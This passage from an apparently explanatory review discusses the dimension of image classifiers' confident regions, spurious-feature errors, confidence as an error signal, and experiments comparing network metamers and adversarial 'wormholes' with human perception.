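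1. Pick a training photograph x₀ of some other class, and d random perpendicular directions in image space.
2. Allow only changes that combine those d directions, so that the available images form a flat slice through x₀.
3. Start at x₀ and follow the gradient within the slice to make the "cat" confidence as high as possible.
4. Repeat this ten times for each of many values of d, with a new photograph and new directions each time.
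5. Fit a curve to the confidence reached, and find the value d* at which it crosses 50 per cent.

The effective dimension of the region is then D − d*, where D is the dimension of image space, because two randomly placed flat spaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In a room, where D = 3, a line and a plane generally meet (1 + 2 = 3), but two lines generally miss (1 + 1 = 2).

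CIFAR-10 images have D = 3,072 dimensions. If slices need at least d* = 40 dimensions to reach the cat region, the region's effective dimension is 3,072 − 40 = 3,032. Slices would need 3,052 dimensions to reach a flat region of only 20 dimensions. For a ResNet with over 90 per cent test accuracy, Fort and colleagues found that every class had an effective dimension of more than 3,000, so d* was always below 72.

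Real regions aren't flat, so the rule needs a replacement. Fort and colleagues project the region onto a sphere around x₀, much as stars appear on the sky, and use the Gaussian width w of the projection. This is the average, over random directions, of how far the projection extends, multiplied by the length of a random vector (about √D). For a flat space of n dimensions, w² is about n, so w² can serve as a dimension for other shapes. Gordon's escape theorem then says that, as long as w is below √(D − d), a random slice misses the region with a probability of at least

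1 − 3.5 exp(−(√(D − d) − w)² / 18)

If 40-dimensional slices hit the region half the time, this probability can't exceed 0.5, so w must be at least √3,032 − 5.9, or about 49, and w² must be at least 2,400. The theorem thus guarantees somewhat less than the 3,032 from simple counting, but far more than 20.

A classifier can have a high effective dimension whether or not it is accurate. In a ten-class classifier whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, the "cat" score has to beat nine others for "cat" to win, which gives nine linear conditions. A random nine-dimensional slice has enough freedom to meet all nine by any margin, because the method lets pixel values leave the range from 0 to 1. Such a classifier would have an effective dimension of at least 3,063 for every class, however well or badly it recognised cats. Comparisons between networks are therefore more informative than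 the value for any one network.

### When the dimension rises and falls

Fort and colleagues made many such comparisons on CIFAR-10:

| Change | Effective dimension | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | rises | rises |
| Wider layers | rises | rises |
| Random labels during training | falls | falls to chance |
| More networks in an ensemble | falls | rises |

For the first comparison, they trained networks on between 250 and 50,000 images, until each network labelled every training image correctly. The dimension rose with the number of images for all ten classes, and rose again when they added altered copies of the images. They suggest, but didn't test directly, that with more examples a network joins regions that would otherwise be separate and smaller.

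Networks can memorise randomly shuffled labels, fitting every training image but learning nothing that carries over to new ones. The regions of these networks had clearly lower dimensions than those of normally trained networks. A network can therefore fit its training set without having regions as large as a normal network's.

The dimension fell partway through training, when confident images became very hard to find in the slices, and rose again towards the end.

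Fort and colleagues also compared the dimension of these regions with the networks' resistance to image corruption. They trained WideResNets of 11 widths, 15 times each, and tested them on images with added noise and on 15 kinds of corruption. Networks with higher-dimensional regions lost less accuracy. But wider networks have higher-dimensional regions, so width may account for much of this pattern.

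An ensemble averages the confidences of several separately trained networks. An image generally gets a high average only if most of the networks assign it high confidence, which is harder to achieve than high confidence from just one. If each network's region has 30 fewer dimensions than the full 3,072, and the regions lie at random angles, the region for an ensemble of three should have 90 fewer, or 2,982. Adding the reductions this way fitted the measurements well for small ensembles. Ensembling was the only method in the study that improved accuracy while lowering the dimension, but this one case is enough to show that better accuracy doesn't require larger regions.

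### Two studies with opposite trends

Robustness is associated with higher dimension in this study, but Salvatore and colleagues found four years later that it is associated with lower dimension. Each study presents its trend as a sign of something fundamental. Both trends can be right, because the studies differ in at least three ways.

Fort and colleagues tested robustness to noise and other corruptions, which are not chosen to fool a particular network, while Salvatore and colleagues tested robustness to deliberate attacks. Fort and colleagues cite earlier work in which resistance to noise predicted resistance to attacks, but the link is unreliable. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, adversarial training lowered the corruption score of all seven convolutional networks that could be compared with a normally trained version. It slightly raised the score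 of ViT-B, a vision transformer, from 34.3 to 36.6.

The networks also differ in their training. The WideResNets in the corruption tests learned from varied but unattacked images, whereas most of the RobustBench networks had adversarial training. Normally trained networks with good accuracy cluster above 3,000 of 3,072 dimensions, and adversarial training can lower the estimate to about 250. The small differences among normally trained networks could easily follow the opposite trend from the much larger difference between them and adversarially trained networks. Similarly, taller basketball players might score more within each league even if the league with shorter players has higher scores.

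This would also explain why more data and larger networks don't raise the dimension of robust networks again. Many of the most robust networks are very large, and developers often train them on extra generated images. Both should raise the dimension, according to the trends that Fort and colleagues found. Adversarial training evidently lowers it by more, unless the difference comes from how the two studies measure dimension.

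A region could well be easy to reach from photographs and still yield samples with little spread. The cuts start from photographs, count an image once the classifier's confidence reaches 50 per cent, and put no limits on pixel values. The 2026 estimates measure how widely samples spread when they start from static, with a confidence threshold of 90 per cent and pixel values kept between 0 and 1.

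Even the figures for photographs disagree. Fort and colleagues give a participation ratio of about 260 for one class of CIFAR-10, while the later study gives about 10. Fort and colleagues also report that 98 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance. With the usual formula, the participation ratio could then be at most 98/0.9², or 121, so they must have calculated theirs differently. Comparing numbers across the two studies therefore requires checking how each was calculated.

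The obvious next step is to apply both methods to the same networks, which neither study did. Even that wouldn't show cause and effect. To test for it, researchers would have to train networks to have larger or smaller regions while keeping the architecture, data and amount of training the same, and then measure accuracy and robustness. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of their networks was trained specifically to reduce dimension.

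For now, a region's dimension is a poor guide to accuracy on new images. Among otherwise similar networks with ordinary training, a higher dimension is probably a mildly good sign. It is of very little use for comparing networks trained in different ways, because a network that has learned nothing, an ensemble that beats its members and a network that resists attacks can all have low-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues also found their downward trend on ImageNet, where they included only networks with at least 70 per cent accuracy, so networks of broadly comparable accuracy can have regions of very different dimension.

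### Natural photographs in the wrong region

Ordinary photographs sometimes fall in the confident region of a class they don't show. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues found that four ImageNet networks label photographs of bird feeders "hummingbird" when no hummingbird is present. The same networks label graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". A feeder is clearly visible in about 15 per cent of ImageNet's hummingbird training images, and another 15 per cent show part of one, so the networks learned to treat the feeder as evidence for the bird.

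To find these photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for patterns of activity inside a robust network that raise a class's score without responding to the object. Human checkers confirmed 322 such patterns in 233 classes. The researchers then ranked nine million photographs by how strongly they triggered a pattern, and kept those that lacked the object. For the classes the researchers describe, between 77 and 179 of the 625 top-ranked photographs passed the strictest test, which required all four networks to give the wrong label.

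Like the blindspot images, the feeders show under-sensitivity, since the bird can disappear without changing the network's answer. But empty feeders are much more likely to occur in new images. A goose-like pattern of one grey level on a terrier is practically impossible to find without a search, while a camera pointed at a garden feeder would often photograph it empty. The network's accuracy on those photographs could be terrible even if its ImageNet score was excellent. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that monitoring test accuracy can't reveal this fault, because the test set has hardly any feeders without birds.

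Some errors of this kind appear in standard tests. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes a network that labels a photograph of a ski mask in front of the Alps "ski", though the photograph contains no skis. Such misleading associations account for up to 15 per cent of the best networks' errors on man-made objects.

Another collection, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. Its makers searched through existing photographs instead of image space. As *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) explains, they ran the network on photographs that users had uploaded, and deleted those it got right or got wrong with low confidence. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.1 per cent on the collection almost by design. This score doesn't measure how common such photographs are, but it shows that natural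 images can lead to confident errors.

### What high confidence is worth

High confidence alone can't signal that an image is misclassified, because modern classifiers are normally highly confident. *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to protect classifiers from being copied, reports a median top confidence above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10. If a classifier labeled an image a goose with 0.99 confidence, but people saw a dog, that confidence would not make the image stand out among photographs of real geese.

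Low confidence is a more useful sign of error. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images. For the transformer ViT-B/16, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A system that sends its least confident answers to a person would therefore catch many errors, but it would miss some made with high confidence.

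One reason for the misses is that confidence has level sets inside the network too. ViT-B/16 summarises each image in 768 numbers just before its final layer, and small changes along 767 of the 768 directions hardly affect the confidence. Shin and Kim tried to recover some of the lost information by measuring how unusual these numbers are for the predicted class, leaving out the directions in which the numbers vary most. Combining this measure with confidence raised the 85.4 per cent for ViT-B/16 only to 85.5, and the largest of the three gains in their main comparison was from 83.2 to 84.1.

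Confidence is a less reliable guide when an object belongs to none of the network's classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a fish) labelled "electric ray". At a confidence threshold that accepts 95 per cent of normal images, a ResNet-50 also accepted 85.8 per cent of the 655, and EVA02-L, a much stronger network, accepted 70.5 per cent. A random score would have accepted 95 per cent.

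These images are unusually hard cases, since they had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet. An image can also pass the threshold without being in a superlevel set at 0.9, because the threshold is the confidence level that 5 per cent of normal images fall below. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detection scores on eight networks trained on ImageNet, and even the best combination accepted 64.4 per cent of these images. On NINCO, an easier set of images from outside the classes, the best score for EVA02-L accepted only 16.9 per cent, compared with 59.4 per cent for the ResNet-50.

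None of these tests involves an attacker. LST is designed to keep confidence in the source class high, so a confidence threshold will rarely catch the images it produces. The extra measure that Shin and Kim propose might catch some of them, but they leave attacks to future work and acknowledge that the measure can't detect an image whose features are typical of the wrong class. Feature-level attacks produce such images by copying the activations of a real goose photograph.

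## How much weight should human judgement of these images carry?

Human judgement is a safe standard for the dog-like goose, even though nobody has tested what people see in it. It is less safe for images made with robust networks, because similar changes to photographs can alter what people report seeing. The results of experiments with people also depend on how researchers search for the images and what they ask about them.

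Balasubramanian and colleagues did not test human subjects. They base their claim that a "human oracle" would see a dog on image-similarity measures such as SSIM and LPIPS and on their own inspection of the pictures.

For the ordinary ResNet-50, this is nearly as good as an experiment. Its final images are only about 3.1 from the target photographs in ℓ2 distance. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) estimate that random changes of up to 30 don't affect which category people report. They also found that changes in this range had very little effect on people when designed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50. The argument also depends little on human judgement, because the network itself classifies the unaltered terrier photograph correctly and people only have to judge whether such a faint pattern can turn a terrier into a goose.

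The robust networks are a harder case. The ResNet-50's final images are at an ℓ2 distance of about 11 from the targets, and DeiT-S's are at 18, and what remains of the source has structure. Balasubramanian and colleagues noticed traces of a terrier in one of the robust ResNet-50's final pictures of a meerkat. LST shaped those traces with the gradients of a robust network, and Gaziv and colleagues found that changes designed using robust networks alter people's answers. Most people would probably still call the picture a meerkat, but only an experiment could show how many would and how sure they would be.

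### Images that a network represents identically

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly the same colour, because the eye reduces every mixture to the responses of three kinds of sensor. Vision scientists call such stimuli metamers. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, applied the idea to artificial networks. The most thorough experiment with people is by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They made a metamer of a photograph as follows:

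1. Run the photograph through a network and record the activations A at one stage.
2. Start from an image of faint grey static, with activations A′ at the same stage.
3. Adjust the pixels by gradient descent to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, for 24,000 steps.
4. Keep the result only if its activations match A better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and the network gives it the same label as the photograph.

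When two images match at one stage, they also match at every later stage, up to small errors. The classifier therefore gives a metamer of a goose photograph nearly the same confidence for every class as it gives the photograph, which is a stricter condition than LST imposes. Unlike LST, the search for a metamer has no target picture, so nothing pulls the image towards a terrier or anything else people would recognise.

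Feather and colleagues used 400 ImageNet photographs for the human test, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bird, dog and knife. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a patch of noise for another 300, and chose one of 16 icons. Random guesses would be right 6 per cent of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people were right about 89 per cent of the time on unaltered photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

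People in the metamer experiments weren't asked whether the metamer and the photograph looked the same, because that test would be too strict. People can tell two photographs of geese apart by details that have nothing to do with being a goose, and a network trained only to name objects doesn't need to preserve those details. But if a network represents geese as people do, people should at least recognise its goose metamers as birds.

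The ten ordinary vision networks failed this test. People recognised metamers from the early stages, but their accuracy fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last ones. The networks still recognised the metamers as well as the original photographs. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave the same result with sounds.

People's wrong answers for late-stage metamers had no detectable pattern. Many of these images look like noise, so people apparently saw nothing in particular in them. This differs from the disagreement over the dog-like goose, where people see a definite object of another class. The metamers are closer to the samples that Salvatore and colleagues drew from the confident regions of ordinary networks, which also look like static.

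### What makes metamers recognisable

Feather and colleagues then looked for the cause. They tested four networks that had learned without labels, by being trained to give similar outputs to different crops of the same image. These networks did about as badly at the final stages, so learning from labels wasn't the cause. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't help either.

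Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise in every vision network tested, whereas training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Metamers from the late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs.

Robustness to attacks doesn't explain the improvement by itself. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this was mostly due to the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

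A comparison of two variants of AlexNet shows this more directly. One smooths the image before each step that lowers its resolution, which stops fine detail from turning into false patterns. The other begins with a fixed stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. The two variants resisted attacks equally well, but people found the first one's metamers much easier to recognise, mainly at the intermediate stages.

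A network can do well on robustness tests, which measure over-sensitivity, and badly with metamers, which reveal under-sensitivity. This would happen if the region it classifies as goose included every recognisable image of a goose but also an enormous amount of static.

Passing the metamer test proves little. Feather and colleagues point out that a system that simply copied its input couldn't recognise anything, but it would pass perfectly because its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself.

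### Do other networks agree with people?

Feather and colleagues tested whether the failure to recognise these images is specific to human vision by showing each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of different networks, how well people recognised the metamers correlated strongly with how well other networks did. Most of what people reject in these images is evidently peculiar to the network they were made from.

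Human judgement of these images usually agrees with the classification by a typical network other than the one under test, which makes it more credible as a standard. The agreement isn't fully independent evidence, though, because the other networks learned largely from the same kind of photographs, with class labels that people had assigned.

An image that several networks represent like the same photograph should then be more recognisable. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) by adjusting one image for several networks in turn, ten steps at a time, for 40,000 steps. One group consisted of four ordinary convolutional networks, the same type as ResNet-50. Other networks recognised this group's late-layer metamers with an average accuracy of 42 per cent, compared with less than 20 per cent in most of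 the team's previous experiments.

They scored the images with about 25 other networks and nine image measures, but did not test them on people. Their results also give a reason for caution about using networks as substitutes for people. A group of robust transformers produced metamers that looked natural, close to reconstructions of the original photographs, but other networks recognised these poorly. If people had labelled them, their judgements might well have differed from the networks'.

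Predictions of brain activity are no safer as a substitute. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs to fit models that predict activity in two visual areas. The models were based on 80 networks, which they grouped into 15 families according to their design. For each family, they made images that every model in it predicted would produce the same brain activity as a given photograph.

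Models from other families often predicted different activity for the same images, even though all the models had been fitted to the same scans. On a scale where 1 is the typical squared difference between two unrelated photographs, the average mismatch was 0.09 for models in the family that made the image and 0.41 for models in other families. A model can therefore predict the brain's responses to photographs reasonably well and still be wrong about which other images the brain treats as equivalent. Feather and colleagues likewise found no significant link between how well networks predict brain responses and how recognisable their metamers are.

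### How the search can decide the verdict

Earlier studies disagreed about whether late layers of ordinary networks represent images as people do. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, trace the disagreement to how researchers generate the test images. A network represents a vast number of images almost identically, and any search finds only a few of them.

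They compared three searches. Each starts from random pixels and changes them to match the network's activations for a photograph, usually in the layer just before the class scores. The plain search does nothing else. The second also favours smooth images, which tend to look more natural. The third also pushes the image as far as possible from the photograph, as measured by LPIPS. They then asked whether the resulting image was closer to the photograph or to the random starting image.

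| Network | People, plain search | LPIPS, plain search | LPIPS, natural-looking | LPIPS, pushed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary (ImageNet) | 5% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, robust (ImageNet) | 99.5% | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary (CIFAR-10) | 0.2% | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| ResNet-18, robust (CIFAR-10) | 96% | 63% | 79% | 0.3% |
| InceptionV3, robust (CIFAR-10) | 82% | 23% | 65% | 3% |
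| VGG16, robust (CIFAR-10) | 39% | 0.3% | 41% | 1% |

The percentages are the share of images judged closer to the photograph. For the robust ResNet-18, the share under LPIPS ranges from almost all to almost none depending on the search, even though the trained network is the same. The search also affects comparisons between networks. The robust ResNet-18 looks far better than InceptionV3 under the plain search, but the two are fairly close under the search for natural-looking images.

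People judged only the images from the plain search, so the rest of the comparison depends on LPIPS. That is a serious weakness for the last column, because the third search makes LPIPS distance as large as possible. Its images would therefore have large LPIPS distances to some extent even if people still saw a resemblance to the photograph. Nanda and colleagues show examples that look nothing like the photograph, but they don't report how people in general judged such images.

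Robust networks also did much worse by LPIPS than by human judgement. LPIPS put about half of the robust ResNet-50's images closer to the photograph, while people put nearly all of them closer. LPIPS does separate robust from ordinary networks as people do, so it is useful for large differences. It would be unwise to predict people's judgements from the LPIPS of 0.219 for LST's images on the robust DeiT-S.

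The figures for people are limited because the alternative to the photograph was random static, so even a poor likeness could count as closer to the photograph. A harder test on ImageNet gives much better evidence of a real resemblance. People had to match each image to one of three similar photographs, where guessing would be right a third of the time, and they matched 97 per cent of the robust ResNet-50's images correctly.

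One can't infer human agreement from a network's accuracy scores. The robust VGG16 and the robust ResNet-18 both label about 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and their robust accuracies are 48 and 51 per cent. Yet people judged 39 per cent of VGG16's images to be closer to the photograph, compared with 96 per cent of ResNet-18's.

Nanda and colleagues recommend the plain search for comparing networks because it isn't designed to favour images that look a certain way. It still favours matches that gradient descent can reach from static, and these may not be typical of all the matches that exist. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly, which could distort comparisons between networks.

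LST deliberately looks for images that resemble another class, and how much this matters depends on the claim. One clear example is enough to show that the goose region contains such images, so the search is a fair way to support that claim. But it can't show what most of the region looks like. A difference between two networks' results also can't show which has the better region unless the search was equally thorough on both.

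### Small changes that alter what people see

Gaziv and colleagues tested the common assumption that people are immune to small image changes of the kind that fool networks. They designed changes using four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, and showed the altered photographs to 119 people.

Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen. The person then picked one of nine labels, such as dog, bird or crab, with no time limit. The researchers corrected the results for lapses of attention, which they measured with easy questions about blue circles and triangles.

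Some changes only had to move the network away from the original label. With the network trained at a budget of 3 and a change of size 30, people gave a label other than the original about 90 per cent of the time. Someone guessing at random among nine labels would do so 89 per cent of the time, so the result shows that people could no longer pick out the original object, but not that they saw something else.

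The second experiment gives much stronger evidence, because the image changes were designed to produce a particular label. People chose the intended label 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. If everyone who didn't see the intended object guessed evenly among all nine labels, people saw it in about 55 per cent of cases. Changes of the same size designed on the ordinary network had no such effect. Neither did a partial cross-fade towards an ordinary photograph of the intended class, such as a dog.

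The effect also appeared with starting pictures from outside the original dataset. People chose the intended label 55 per cent of the time when the starting pictures came from the internet and social media, and 70 per cent when they were random static, although for some classes the altered static often looked unconvincing.

The result for static complicates the contrast between people and networks. Salvatore and colleagues found that ordinary networks become confident after tiny changes to static. People can also find animals in static after a limited change, but a change of 30 is not tiny. It averages 20 grey levels per pixel, about ten times the gap between LST's final images and their targets. Choosing "bird" from nine buttons is also a much weaker judgement than being 90 per cent sure that there is a bird. The buttons had no "none of these" option, so people were restricted to the listed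 classes, as softmax restricts a network.

Gaziv and colleagues call the altered images "wormholes" because a short move in image space leads to a distant category. A short move here is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which they put at about 130. The changes are small compared with replacing the picture, but people could easily notice many of them in a side-by-side comparison.

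### Did people make mistakes?

The new answers can be called errors only if the correct answer doesn't change with people's opinion. Gaziv and colleagues treat the photograph's original label as correct, while Tramèr and colleagues used the label that people gave the altered digits. If most people see a bird in an altered photograph of a frog, they are wrong by the first standard, whereas a network that answers "frog" is wrong by the second.

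Both methods are reasonable, but for different purposes. The original label is the right one for someone who wants to know what was in front of the camera. Someone who wants a network to describe pictures as people would should accept the new label, since a picture altered enough to look like a bird may be a picture of a bird, however it was made.

The two standards agree about the dog-like goose, which is a photograph of a terrier apart from a faint pattern. They also agree about static that a network classifies as a goose with high confidence, because no goose was photographed and people don't see one. They differ mainly when the change to the image is of intermediate size, as may be the case for LST's images from robust networks.

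For some tasks, the correct label depends on facts that people can misjudge. A biopsy, for example, can prove a radiologist wrong about a tumour. In such cases a network may be right to use patterns that people don't notice, so an image that people can't interpret isn't automatically evidence against it. But altering the pixels of a scan doesn't change the patient, so a network that changes its diagnosis after such an alteration has still made an error.

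### Unequal tests

The experiments give researchers far more access to networks than to people. A single gradient calculation shows how a small change to each of an image's 150,528 pixel values would affect a network's confidence. To test people the same way, researchers would have to change one value at a time, show the picture and ask about it. People couldn't report the effect of so small a change. Even if they could, testing each value once at three seconds a trial would take 125 hours, and doing so for all 400 steps of a single LST run would take nearly six years.

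Nobody can therefore run LST on a person. Gaziv and colleagues instead used robust networks to guide their changes to the images, and describe their results as lower bounds on how easily people's answers can change. A better guide might find smaller image changes that have the same effect. The failure of attacks designed on ordinary networks shows only that those attacks don't transfer to people.

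This lack of access also leaves open whether each person has metamers that nobody else would recognise. Feather and colleagues raise this possibility and admit that they can't test it. They argue against it mainly because changes to training and design made networks' metamers less peculiar, which suggests that recognising objects doesn't inevitably produce such peculiarities. That is a fair point about networks, but it doesn't establish how peculiar each person's metamers are.

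*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct search on a small scale. It alters a reference picture in directions taken from a robust ResNet-50, and sets the size of each new change according to whether a person could tell the previous pictures apart. The network supplies only the directions, and the person's answers determine how far the picture can change before the difference is noticeable. The experiment used three directions from each of three layers, and moved both ways along each, which gave 18 directions in total. This is progress, but 18 is very few compared with the 150,528 dimensions of the image space, and finding where a change becomes noticeable is much easier than finding a distant picture that looks the same.

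Kamao and colleagues found that people were worse at noticing changes based on an early layer than changes based on a later one, and conclude that the network matches people less well in its early processing. Feather and colleagues found the biggest mismatch in the late stages. But Kamao and colleagues asked people whether pictures look the same, while Feather and colleagues asked which object they show. Kamao and colleagues also used a summary of each layer that records which features occur together but not where they are. A claim that a network agrees with people therefore means little unless we know which judgement people made.

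The answers people can choose from also affect the results. Feather and colleagues note that a short list lets people get some answers right on images they can barely make out. This strengthens their finding about ordinary networks, because people failed to recognise the late-stage metamers even with a list. It weakens the evidence that robust networks have recognisable metamers. It also makes people look easier to mislead in the wormhole experiment, where someone who would freely describe a picture as "a frog with odd feathery patches" has to choose between "frog" and "bird".

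Short viewing times are a less likely explanation for the wormholes. Gaziv and colleagues used viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds when they repeated the test that moved people away from the original label, and the effects hardly changed. They didn't test unlimited viewing, which would be the better comparison for someone who labels photographs at a desk.

### What a fair comparison would require

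People and networks should be tested on attacks designed without direct access to either. Gaziv and colleagues came close to this by testing each altered picture on a second network, trained separately from the guide but with the same architecture and training method. People needed about twice as large a change as this second network to show the same effect, a much smaller gap than the usual comparison with ordinary networks suggests. But the second network still resembled the guide far more than people do. Testing the pictures on robust networks of quite different designs would show how much of the remaining gap is due to that resemblance.

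People and the network should also answer the same question. If people choose among nine labels, the network's 1,000 confidences should be combined into the same nine. If the claim is about confident regions, people need a way to say how sure they are and to answer "none of these", and the network needs an equivalent option. Otherwise a person's hesitant guess gets the same weight as a network's prediction made with 0.99 confidence.

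A simple first experiment on blindspot images would be to have people name what they see in LST's final images, in their own words and with no time limit. They would see these images mixed in with the untouched target photographs and copies of those photographs with random noise of the same ℓ2 size. If people named the final images less reliably than the noisy copies, the traces of the source would be affecting what they see. The traces almost certainly wouldn't have this effect in the images for the ordinary ResNet-50. For the robust DeiT-S, the result is hard to predict, and it would show how many of the model's supposed blindspots people also find ambiguous.

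Final images from different networks aren't equally hard to name, because LST stopped further from its targets on the robust ones. Researchers could address this by using the whole path. They could show people pictures from successive steps between the goose and the terrier, with each person seeing only one picture from a given path, and find the point at which half of them stop answering "goose". They could then find the same point for networks that played no part in making the path. The distance between the two points would measure how much further along the path a network continues to classify the picture as a goose than people do, and nobody would have to decide in advance which pictures still show one.
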